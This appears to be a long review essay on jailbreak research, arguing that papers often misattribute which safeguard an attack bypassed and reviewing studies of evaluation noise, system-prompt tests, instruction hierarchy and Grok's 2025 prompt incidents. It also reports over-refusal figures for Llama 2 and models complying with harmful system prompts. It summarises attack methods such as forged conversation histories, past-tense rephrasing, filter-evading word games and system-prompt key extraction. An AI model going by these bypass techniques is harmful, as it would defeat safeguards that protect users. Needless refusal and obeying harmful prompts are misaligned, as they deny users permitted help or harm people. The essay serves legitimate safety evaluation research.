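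*Chain-of-Lure* (2025) confuses trained refusal with output checking in its notation. It represents a "safety guardrail" as a function φ, which takes the model's answer and returns 0 if the answer is unsafe. The model would typically block a plain harmful request, so φ returns 1. When a jailbreak bypasses "this safeguard", φ returns 0. But a function that checks answers this way is an output filter or a judge, and by returning 0 it has caught the attack. The safeguard that failed is the model's trained refusal. The surrounding text does say that jailbreaks exploit weaknesses in safety training, so the intended meaning is fairly clear, but someone who built a defence from the formula would build a filter or judge instead of strengthening the trained refusal.

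A wrong assumption about how developers patch attacks has more serious consequences. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) argues that developers can easily patch known black-box attacks, which need only the model's inputs and outputs, "by RLHF". Developers can train the model to refuse the published prompts, but they can also train a new filter, as Anthropic did after the reported bypass of Fable 5 in June 2026. A filter leaves the model itself as vulnerable as before, so an old attack could work again on any route that lacks the filter. A researcher who assumes that every patch is RLHF would wrongly conclude that the model had learned to refuse the attack.

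*Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (2025) begins in the usual way, with RLHF and rule-based fine-tuning as the leading safety techniques, but it attributes the weakness it exploits to "the reliance on client-supplied conversation history". Some systems accept whatever record of the conversation the user's software sends, so an attacker can send a false one. The model's trained refusal also fails, since the model writes the harmful answer, but the company could fix the weakness without any training by keeping its own record. The access route also matters, because software that calls an API often supplies the history itself, while a person typing into a chat window normally cannot rewrite what the chatbot said earlier.

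Surveys make the most sweeping claims for RLHF. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) says that models such as GPT-4, Llama and Claude have "proved" that RLHF is effective for safety. Developers used RLHF on all three, but they also used other methods, so the models alone can't prove that RLHF works. The claim is weakest for Claude, because Anthropic moved early to AI feedback on harm.

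### Two studies of prompts from the internet

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected 448 jailbreak prompts from forums and prompt-sharing sites and combined them with 161 questions that break OpenAI's policies. They tested the combinations on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, and people labelled the answers. They also asked 92 volunteers to write jailbreaks, and found that even inexperienced ones often succeeded. They then built an AI assistant that reworked 766 failed prompts, 729 of which worked after the changes.

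In the threat model that Yu and colleagues describe, the attacker wants to bypass the model's "built-in defense", and they acknowledge that the mechanism "remains black-box". They define a jailbreak broadly enough to cover any constraint that a developer imposes. That definition is enough to support their main finding, that ordinary people can get prohibited answers out of these products.

Yu and colleagues go beyond what they measured only when they explain why jailbreaks work. Developers train models both to satisfy users and to refuse some requests, and the team thinks a jailbreak tips the balance towards satisfying the user. This may well be right, but counting harmful answers cannot test it. Their attacker has full access to the "public interface", which could mean ChatGPT's website or OpenAI's API.

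Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, identified 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They built a test set of 107,250 samples from questions in 13 forbidden categories and ran it on six models. The five most effective prompts succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for more than 240 days.

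"Do Anything Now" distinguishes RLHF from "external safeguards", meaning filters, and tests three filters separately. OpenAI's moderation tool lowered the attack success rate by 9.1 percentage points, OpenChatKit's filter by 3.0 and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails by 1.9. Because the researchers added the filters themselves, they knew which safeguard was present and could compare results with and without it, so their claims are better supported than most in this literature.

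Their claim about RLHF is weaker. One of their main findings is that models trained with RLHF resist plain forbidden questions but offer little resistance to jailbreak prompts. This fairly describes some of the models they tested. But those models came from different companies and differed in size, training data and much else, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF. Measuring that effect would require comparing two versions of one model that differ only in whether they were trained with RLHF.

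Dolly, an open model in the same test, gave forbidden answers to plain requests, with no jailbreak prompt, 85.7% of the time. By the definition in *Addition by Subtraction*, most of those requests could not count as jailbreaks, because Dolly had nothing to bypass.

The choice of questions raises a similar doubt. Both studies used OpenAI's usage policy to decide what was forbidden. In Shen and colleagues' results, political lobbying had the highest success rate, at 85.5%, followed by legal opinions at 79.4%. The test set also included malware and hate speech, which had lower success rates. A usage policy sets rules for customers, and a company may forbid a customer to run a lobbying campaign without training its model to refuse every request for a persuasive letter. If OpenAI had no safeguard against some of these requests, a high success rate on them would reflect a difference between its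 rules for customers and its rules for the model, rather than a technical failure.

Shen and colleagues were more cautious in describing a change they saw in ChatGPT. In the version released on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time. They took this as a sign of "an undisclosed safeguard", which leaves open whether OpenAI had retrained the model or added a filter. Changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts weakened the safeguard, raising the prompts' success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

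### A moderation page as evidence of fine-tuning

*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) is a good survey, but it cites some unsuitable sources for its description of alignment. Shayegani and colleagues write that developers put models through alignment to stop dangerous answers, "where the model is fine-tuned to prevent inappropriate responses". Judging by their labels, the three references for this statement are a page on OpenAI's moderation, Bing's terms of use and Google's principles. Terms of use are a contract with users and are unlikely to explain how a company trained its model. The moderation page is a worse choice, because the survey later cites the same page for OpenAI's moderation tool, which it correctly describes as an external safeguard.

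They clearly know the difference. Their background section explains RLHF and cites the right papers for it, including Ouyang et al. and Bai et al., and one of their diagrams shows a chatbot with internal defences from training and external ones around it. The mistake is in one set of references, but a newcomer who followed them would find a page about a filter cited as proof of fine-tuning, and might reasonably conclude that the two are the same.

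Elsewhere in the survey, Shayegani and colleagues treat a guess as fact. Researchers had found that ChatGPT no longer gave out people's email addresses when asked directly. Shayegani and colleagues write that this is "likely due to safety training", but drop the "likely" in the next sentence, where they write that "breaking this safety training requires jailbreak prompts". ChatGPT later began to resist those prompts too, and they conjecture that OpenAI had patched it by hand, which could mean new training, a new filter or a new line in the system prompt.

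Bing gave out email addresses on request, and the survey discusses this under a heading about companies applying alignment unevenly. But Bing could search the web, as Shayegani and colleagues point out. Looking up an address on a public page is different from reciting it from memory, and the developer may have chosen to allow lookups.

They also repeat some of Shen and colleagues' results, from an earlier version of that study with 666 jailbreak prompts. They list Dolly, with a success rate of 89.0%, among models they call vulnerable "despite their safety-training objectives". Plain questions already succeeded 85.7% of the time, so the jailbreak prompts added only about 3 points. In this earlier version, OpenAI's moderation tool lowered success by 3.2 points and OpenChatKit by 5.8, but in the later version OpenChatKit was the less effective of the two filters. A filter's measured value depends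 on which attacks the researchers collected, even when they know exactly which filter they are testing.

The survey by Shayegani and colleagues is at its best where it distinguishes external filters from the model's safety alignment. It describes a test in which an automated attack succeeded against Claude's chat interface only about 2.1% of the time. The researchers attributed this to an input filter, because Claude often produced no text at all. When they used a word game to hide the forbidden terms, the attack got past the filter and worked far more often. The survey also describes MasterKey as an attack on external filters, whereas *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) lists it among methods for "bypassing the safety alignment". *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses almost the same phrase for jailbreaks in general.

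| Work | What jailbreaks bypass, as described | What the description leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| *Addition by Subtraction* | Safety-aligned behaviour | Which procedure produced the behaviour |
| *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* | Safety alignment mechanisms | Whether filters count as alignment |
| *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* | Safety alignment | Why the list includes an attack on filters |
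| *Chain-of-Lure* | A guardrail, also described as trained refusal | Whether the guardrail is inside the model |
| *Dialogue Injection Attack* | Built-in safety and ethical guidelines | Whether developers patch by training or by filter |
| *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* | Safety protocols, through a flaw in the system's design | How much the trained refusal contributed |
| Yu and colleagues | A built-in defence of unknown mechanism | Whether a filter was active |
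| Shen and colleagues | Built-in safeguards, with three filters tested separately | What OpenAI changed in November 2023 |
| Shayegani and colleagues | Alignment in one place, internal and external defences in another | Which safeguard stopped ChatGPT from giving out addresses |

These works are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common each habit is. No one appears to have published a count of papers that misdescribe safety training.

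### How often researchers identify the model

The closest available count of how papers misdescribe what they bypass covers a more basic fault, failing to specify the model. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) searched eight leading security and software engineering conferences for work from 2023 and 2024. From more than 1,000 candidates, it kept 72 papers in which a language model was essential to the method. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for nine common faults, then settled their disagreements. Only 25 of the 648 ratings had to go to a larger group.

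Every paper had at least one of the faults, and researchers had discussed only 15.7% of the faults in their own papers. The most common fault, which none of the papers discussed, was what Evertz and colleagues call model ambiguity. Of the 72 papers, 53 (73.6%) gave too little detail to identify the models, and another nine gave too little to identify some of them.

The rule behind that figure is strict, because a paper fails if it omits even one required detail about its models. It must give each model's exact name and, where it applies, the dated version (called a snapshot), the identifier of a downloaded copy, and the level of quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory). Some of the 53 papers may have lacked only one of these, and not all of the 53 are attack papers. About half of the 72 study the security or safety of language models, and the others use models for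 jobs such as finding and repairing software bugs. Papers on the models themselves had about 20% of the nine faults on average, compared with 28% for papers on repairing bugs, so attack research is probably no worse than related research.

For a model on a company's servers, the guidelines also require researchers to say whether they used the API or the website. Evertz and colleagues explain that the two "may differ in content moderation, system prompts, or other hidden context". If a paper reports that "Claude" refused 60% of a set of requests, for example, some of those refusals may be due to the instructions in Anthropic's apps, which do not apply to the API. Readers who don't know which was used cannot list the safeguards that might have been responsible.

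The second fault that bears on attack research is over-generalisation, or drawing conclusions about models that nobody tested. Evertz and colleagues found it in 34 papers (47.2%). It affected 14 throughout and 19 in part, and was likely in one more. In a typical case, a paper attacks a small open model as a stand-in and then makes claims about GPT. Under the guidelines, testing only the API and then making claims about the website also counts.

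The 47.2% figure is less reliable than the 73.6%. Reviewers marked a paper as partly affected for vague statements about what "LLMs" can or cannot do, which many readers would forgive. They also agreed less often about this fault than about any other. Their agreement was 0.27, compared with 0.69 for missing model details, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

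Two other faults affect attack papers directly. In 23 papers (31.9%), researchers relied or probably relied on one fixed or inadequate prompt. This includes testing a model's resistance to attack with only a generic system prompt, which may make the model look weaker than it is in a real product. In 15 papers, researchers used or probably used a model to label data or judge answers without checking its work, although nine of them discussed the risk. The reviewers also found actual or probable overlap between training and test data in 47 papers, and inputs too long for the model in 24.

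All of these are faults in method or reporting. A paper can give the snapshot, route and date but still attribute a filter's effect to RLHF, or describe every safeguard correctly but omit the snapshot. The 73.6% therefore shows how often a reader would struggle to find out whether researchers misdescribed safety training, not how often they did.

### One name, several results

In one test of how much a missing detail can affect results, Evertz and colleagues repeated a published method for detecting hate speech whose description named the model only as GPT-4. The three versions of GPT-4 they tried caught 82%, 41% and 62% of the hateful posts, so the choice of version could halve the number of posts a filter using this method catches.

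Another test measured resistance to attack. The researchers put a secret key in the system prompt, told the model never to reveal it, and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack. An attempt succeeded if the key appeared in the answer, so the test needed no judge.

The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key in 4.63% of attempts, and the January 2024 snapshot leaked it in 16.11%. With samples of this size, chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. Updates therefore do not necessarily make a model safer. A paper that identified the model only as "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either rate.

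Snapshots of other OpenAI models differed less from each other. Two GPT-4 snapshots leaked in 9.56% and 8.05% of attempts, three GPT-4 Turbo snapshots in 1.81% to 2.31%, and three GPT-4o snapshots in 0.10% to 1.01%. Evertz and colleagues call these differences notable. That seems too strong for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, since two runs of 1,000 attempts on the same snapshot could easily differ by as much.

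They also compared copies of open models at different quantisation levels. Some copies came from Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own computer, and others from TheBloke, a supplier of compressed models. The table gives the share of attempts that extracted the key.

| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Not quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7b, Ollama | 69.52% | 15.49% | 14.29% | 18.21% |
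| CodeLlama 7b, TheBloke | 67.35% | 58.16% | 63.27% | 19.39% |
| Llama 2 7b, Ollama | 1.61% | 4.02% | 5.73% | 6.14% |
| Llama 2 7b, TheBloke | 13.88% | 29.59% | 6.64% | 11.22% |
| Llama 3.1 8b, Ollama | 32.33% | 16.87% | 10.04% | 21.18% |

Evertz and colleagues conclude that heavily compressed models appear more vulnerable. The results for CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 fit that conclusion, but Ollama's Llama 2 was safest at 2 bits. A model's source made as much difference as its compression. At 4 bits, one copy of CodeLlama leaked the key in 15% of attempts and the other in 58%, so a model's name and number of bits are not enough to predict the result.

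The compressed copies of CodeLlama came from the same model and had the same safety training as the original, yet the success rate ranged from about 14% to 70%. A researcher who tested one copy and attributed the result to the developer's preference training could be measuring the effect of compression.

The secret-key test measures whether a model obeys an instruction in its system prompt while under attack. A model could be poor at keeping secrets but good at refusing to help build a bomb, so the test's percentages do not apply to trained refusals.

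### The critiques of 2025

In early 2025 three papers argued that jailbreak research had deeper problems than missing version numbers. The first, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), is about noise. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues ran one well-known attack on one open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and varied only set-up details that a careful researcher might choose either way, such as the template that formats the conversation, the rule for excluding unusable characters, and quantisation. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. When they left out the system prompt, it fell to 47%, although someone who thinks of a system prompt as a safeguard would expect removing it to help the attacker.

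Small samples add to the uncertainty. Most collections of harmful prompts contain between 100 and 500, and researchers often use only 40 or 50 of them. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, 75 of 150 prompts succeed, which gives a measured rate of 50% with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 58%. A reported increase from 50% to 55% on a set of that size is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement.

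Judges make errors too, and repeated attempts make a false success more likely. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and an attacker tries 100 times on a model that never gives a harmful answer. The chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found that the choice of judge changed the measured success rate by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks. They recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence.

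A judge model can also make a defence look safer than it is. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a developer filters outputs with the same model that researchers use as the judge. The filter removes everything the judge would classify as harmful, so the system scores as perfectly safe. Harmful answers that the model fails to detect still reach users but don't affect the score.

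Rando and colleagues are most concerned about closed products. Companies update these products without notice and often respond to a reported attack with "additional filters or fine-tuning against that specific attack". A researcher who repeats an old experiment is then testing a whole system with an unknown number of defences, and cannot measure progress on any one of them.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, come closest to describing the problem of misattribution. They write that when a closed model becomes harder to attack, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer improved the model, added a filter or did something else. Their example is an automated attack from 2023 that worked on the largest commercial models. Some of those models soon resisted it, but it remains unclear whether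 they had become more robust in general or their developers had blocked that one attack. The paper shares four authors with the one by Beyer and colleagues, so the two are not independent, but Rando and colleagues reached similar conclusions separately.

As a remedy, Schwinn and colleagues propose studying simpler questions on open models. Researchers might train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a secret phrase, then measure how well an attack algorithm gets the model to reveal the key. This is much like the test Evertz and colleagues ran, and it avoids arguments about what counts as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues also want companies to offer research APIs with fixed versions and to disclose more about their safety systems.

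Advocates of studying only tidy problems acknowledge the main objection themselves, which is that real attackers rarely face a bare model and some weaknesses appear only when a system's parts interact. Some of the most embarrassing failures were also found by probing real systems. For example, researchers found that putting a harmful request into the past tense got past the safeguards of most leading models, which a field that studied only tidy problems might have missed.

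Rando and colleagues sensibly distinguish two good reasons to attack a model: to expose a real danger, or to learn something general about how models fail. A paper should make clear which purpose its attack serves. An attack on a whole product can expose a danger even if researchers don't identify the part that failed. Learning how models fail requires a controlled experiment, and a loose reference to RLHF does the most damage in that kind of work.

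Others question what researchers count. A post on ICLR Blogposts, a machine-learning conference's blog, criticizes jailbreak papers for becoming a contest for slightly higher success rates. It credits most recent gains in robustness to closed systems with many components, and warns that the worst attacks still get through. *How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of an ICML talk, argues that many safety benchmarks no longer match what developers' policies require. Models have moved away from flat, judgmental refusals. If a benchmark counts every answer without a refusal as a successful attack, a careful partial answer of the kind OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give would register as a jailbreak even when every safeguard had worked as intended.

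All of these critics see some value in the research. Beyer and colleagues concede that small tests need few resources and can reveal large effects, and that image generation advanced quickly even though its standard measures were poor. Noise of this kind seriously weakens a claim that one attack beats another by five points, but it hardly affects the finding that a prompt from a public forum worked 95% of the time.

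### Boilerplate and secrecy

A researcher whose paper names the wrong safeguard could reply that the sentence is boilerplate. Nearly every jailbreak paper has a line about bypassing safety alignment, writers copy it from one another, and the experiments would be the same without it. The line is sometimes accurate. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* examines what happens inside a model during an attack, which requires access to the weights, and a downloaded model usually has little to bypass except its training.

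One way to test the excuse is to replace the phrase with "safeguards" and see whether any conclusion changes. None of Yu and colleagues' measurements would change. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* is a less clear case. It opens with the stock phrase, describes how attacks have become automated, and infers a need for new alignment methods. With "safeguards" substituted, the argument no longer favours alignment, because a better filter might meet the need just as well. *Dialogue Injection Attack* clearly fails the test, because its claim that known attacks are easy to patch assumes that developers patch by RLHF.

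Boilerplate also does harm as it spreads, because a survey writer who sees the same claim in fifty papers may assume that fifty groups confirmed it, when none of them tested it.

Companies do not publish a full list of the safeguards on each route, and they change them without warning. This secrecy explains why a researcher cannot name the safeguard an attack bypassed, but it does not justify naming one anyway. Yu and colleagues could not have said which mechanism they had beaten, because OpenAI and Google had not disclosed it, and they rightly wrote that they did not know.

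Some of the facts were never secret, since researchers always know whether they used a website or an API, and on what date. They can usually look up the model snapshot, and for a downloaded model they can record the exact copy. Evertz and colleagues ask for little more than this, but 53 papers did not provide it. Companies have also begun to reveal more than they did in 2023. For example, Anthropic's API has a field that can name the filter behind a block.

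Switching to open models, as Schwinn and colleagues recommend, removes most of the secrecy, but it means researchers are again testing a stand-in. They can draw precise conclusions about what they defeated in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but may still learn little about ChatGPT. Anyone who wants to make a claim about ChatGPT's training has to choose between testing ChatGPT, whose safeguards are unknown, and testing a different model whose safeguards are known.

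## Tests that change only the system prompt

The system prompt is the easiest of a chatbot's safeguards to test on its own. Anyone with API access can send the same harmful requests with and without a safety prompt and change nothing else. Researchers have made this comparison since 2023, and their results count against two beliefs. One is that a chatbot's safety rules are contained in its system prompt, so an attacker who gets the chatbot to reveal the prompt has defeated them. The other is that the prompt matters so little that a test can leave it out.

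### Llama 2 and its default prompt

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with a default system prompt of a few sentences. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reprints the prompt, which calls for helpful answers and prohibits "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content".

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested when chatbots refuse too much, using 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as where to buy a can of coke. The researchers asked the largest Llama 2 chat model these questions and classified its answers by hand. With the default system prompt, the model refused 38% of the questions outright and another 21.6% in part. Without the prompt, it refused 14% outright and 15.6% in part. It still refused to help someone beat their partner at checkers, for example, though it would explain how to build a weapon in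 Minecraft. The prompt therefore accounted for about half of the needless refusals, and the rest most likely came from training.

With no system prompt, Mistral 7B, an open model, fully or partly refused only 1.6% of the harmless questions, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests in the test. Adding a safety prompt reduced its unsafe answers but raised its refusals of harmless questions to 18.8%. The belief that the safety rules are in the prompt is nearly right for this model and about half right for Llama 2.

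Meta removed the default prompt after Röttger and colleagues, among others, criticised the refusals. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), which ran 100 harmful requests on 15 models with and without a safety prompt, notes that Llama 2's developers by then advised against using one. Two papers that tested "Llama 2 with default settings" a few months apart could therefore have tested different systems.

### Seventy-two prompts on thirteen models

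A prompt can raise the refusal rate in two ways. It can help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it can make the model refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two with a method from psychology called signal detection theory. If H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, then

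d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from 50%, measured in standard deviations of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower c means it refuses more readily, whatever the request.

One study tested 72 short system prompts of eight types, which instructed the model, for example, to answer directly, refuse harmful requests or ask about unclear ones. Ten open models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests with each prompt. Because of the cost, this part of the study used only 28 to 30 requests for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

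All 13 models refused more readily under the "refuse" prompts (average c of 0.302) than under the "answer" prompts (0.553). Prompt type affected d′ much less, and the direction of that effect varied between models. More detailed prompts also made models readier to refuse, but did not significantly increase d′. The table converts some of these numbers back into refusal rates. The first two rows assume a typical d′ of 2.4, and the last two give a weak and a strong model the same average c of 0.435.

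| Case | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Typical model, "answer" prompts | 74% | 4% |
| Typical model, "refuse" prompts | 82% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (d′ = 0.98) | 52% | 18% |
| Gemma-4-31B (d′ = 3.02) | 86% | 3% |

The stricter prompt leads to more refusals of both unsafe and safe requests, while the better model refuses more unsafe requests and fewer safe ones. In a paper that reports only refusals of harmful requests, the stricter prompt would look like a pure improvement.

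The study has limits as evidence about attacks. Its unsafe requests included no jailbreaks. Gupta and Tanwisuth also ran every request without a system prompt, but their main statistics exclude those runs and only compare system prompts with each other. The results for the three commercial models are weak evidence because only eight of the requests shared by all 13 models were unsafe.

The judge was a small model that saw only the answers. On 105 answers from the commercial models, it agreed with a human rater 69% of the time. It recognised most plain refusals, but only 5 of the 27 answers that the rater said combined a refusal or limit with safe help. Even when the judge recognised such answers, the analysis counted them as non-refusals, so a model that declines and offers an alternative can look more permissive than it is. Gupta and Tanwisuth separately recorded answers that a provider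 had blocked and did not score them, so the refusal rate excludes at least some of the filters' effect.

Smaller tests from 2026 also give mixed results. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split harmful goals into fragments that a model had to piece together. A system prompt asking the model to consider the harm of the combined information improved safety in all three models tested, but its effect on harmless requests varied. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested safety prompts on four models that process images and found limited, inconsistent gains. The prompts also increased needless refusals, and one model refused 43.7% of one set of harmless questions. The study excluded a fifth model, Molmo2, because it has no separate place for a system prompt, and putting the text in the user's message would have been a different test.

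The most extreme figures come from SplxAI, a security firm that sells software for strengthening system prompts. In July 2025 it ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios on xAI's Grok 4 model, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. In SplxAI's results, Grok 4 scored 0.42 out of 100 for safety with no system prompt. SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* reports a score of 98.81 with a basic prompt, and the model scored 100 with a prompt that the firm's software had strengthened. The last result is partly an advertisement for that software. But most of the gain came from a basic prompt that any customer could write, and the firm's commercial interest can't easily explain a gap of 98 points.

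xAI agreed that the prompt mattered. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published that August, credits the refusal policy in the system prompt with greatly reducing harmful answers. It reports that Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests in six languages, but gives no rate without the prompt, so a reader cannot tell how much of the result to credit to the safety training that the card also mentions.

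A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) disclosed that xAI placed a fixed safety prompt before every conversation with that newer model, even through the API, and added the customer's own system prompt after it. A researcher who repeated SplxAI's test on this model without sending a system prompt would still have been testing it with xAI's safety prompt in place.

### The same prompt on differently trained models

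A system prompt works only as far as the model has learned to follow it. The model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one stretch of text, with markers between them, and nothing in this format forces it to obey the system prompt over the user. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argues that models often gave both the same priority, which made many attacks possible. The researchers, at OpenAI, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize the system prompt, then the user's message, then text from tools such as web search.

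The researchers trained the model on artificial conversations. In some, the user's instruction fits the system prompt, such as asking a car-sales chatbot to speak Spanish, and the model learns to follow it. In others, the two conflict, such as when the user tells the same chatbot to sell a car for a dollar, and the model learns to answer as if it had never seen the user's instruction, or to refuse if it can't continue without it. The training improved robustness by up to 63% on their tests. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although they had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data.

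In their most relevant comparison, they gave a model without the new training a system prompt that spelled out the same order of priority. The prompted model did far worse than the trained model. Adding the prompt to the trained model sometimes gave the best result.

Testing a model with and without a safety prompt measures what the prompt does for that model, and the result may not carry over to another. Suppose two models each answer 40% of a set of harmful requests when they have no system prompt. With the same safety prompt, the first answers 5% and the second 35% (these figures are invented). The first model's 35-point improvement can't be credited to the prompt alone, because the same prompt improved the second by only 5 points, or to training alone, because both models answered the same share of requests without the prompt.

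In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues tested an attack that disables trained refusal. They found that the default system prompt substantially reduced the attack's success on Llama 2 but made no significant difference on Qwen, a family of Chinese models.

Developers now train this obedience deliberately. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) adds that ordinary training data reinforces it, because the assistant follows the system prompt in most example conversations. The training is still incomplete. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that no published method had gone beyond three or four levels of priority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models infer where a text came from partly from its style, and can give the style more weight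 than the markers (summarised in Willison, 2026).

Obedience to the system prompt can also make a model less safe, because whoever writes the prompt may want something harmful. By 2026 xAI was training its refusal policy into the model, and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports almost no harmful answers in ordinary chat tests. But the model had also become better at following system prompts. When testers used a system prompt that encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4. In 2025, Anthropic similarly found that an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4 complied too readily with harmful system prompts. API customers can write the system prompt, while chat app users usually cannot, so this weakness matters much more for API access than for chat apps.

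### Grok's prompt in 2025

Grok also replies to posts on X, and in 2025 xAI blamed the system prompt for several scandals over those replies. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt early on 14 May, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

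This explanation is plausible because an added instruction would make a chatbot suddenly bring up one subject repeatedly, and accidentally retraining a model overnight is unlikely. But xAI's statement did not name the person responsible or include the altered text, so outsiders could not verify the explanation.

In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's account, which was more detailed this time. An update had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI's staff then experimented with the prompt to find the lines responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human.

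Changing individual lines and watching the output is the right method, and it makes this statement stronger than the one in May. But the quoted account gives no results from the experiments, and one part of it is hard to reconcile with xAI's published record. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about political correctness and did not find it. The line may well have been in the live prompt, since xAI updated the public copy by hand. If so, anyone who tested Grok that week with the published prompt was testing a different system from the one on X.

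Even if the prompt contained every line that xAI named, it may not have been the whole cause. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported sceptically that xAI blamed the prompt rather than the underlying model, and pointed out how little xAI had revealed about Grok's training. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, concluded that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably both played a part. xAI's experiments could show that Grok behaved better without those lines, but not that another model would have praised Hitler with them. Testing the same lines on a few other companies' models would have been an easy way to find out.

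These incidents are better evidence that a bad instruction can overcome what a model learned in training than for the broader claim, which people sometimes take them to prove, that Grok's safety came from its prompt. In both accounts, the trouble came from harmful lines that someone had added or restored, and neither mentions a missing safety rule. No attacker had extracted anything.

### Why Anthropic doesn't mind a leak

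Anthropic publishes system prompts for Claude's apps, so anyone can read many of the instructions that an attacker might extract. In its 2026 description of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic states that techniques for getting Claude to reveal its system prompt "are not cybersecurity risks" and that it does not intend to prevent them. The same document lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and monitoring as the safeguards Anthropic relies on for dangerous cybersecurity requests. Reading the prompt does not disable any of these, so the alleged leak of Fable 5's prompt in 2026 would not have shown, on its own, that any of them had failed.

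xAI relied much more on its prompt in 2025, but it published the prompts for its consumer products as well. The rules still applied after people had read them. A reader of Grok's refusal policy knows what the policy forbids, and Grok still has the policy in front of it when the reader's next message arrives.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, takes nearly the same view. It included prompt leakage among its ten main risks for language models in 2025, but *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. The danger comes from what developers put in the prompt. If a company has written a database password into it, a leak reveals the password. If a bank's chatbot relies only on a sentence in its prompt to enforce a $5,000 transaction limit, the bank is at risk whether or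 not anyone sees the sentence, because the bank's own software should enforce the limit.

OWASP also points out that attackers can work out most of a prompt's rules by using the chatbot and seeing what it refuses. In one of its example attacks, someone extracts a prompt that forbids offensive content and code execution, then uses prompt injection to get around those rules. The injection causes the damage. Knowing the prompt's wording may make the injection easier, as Wallace and colleagues also warn, but it is still a separate attack that can fail.

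OWASP's advice against using the prompt as a security control is consistent with SplxAI's results, in which a basic prompt made a very large difference. A prompt can stop most harmful answers and still be a poor safeguard where even one failure is unacceptable. OWASP therefore recommends an independent check on the output, outside the model.

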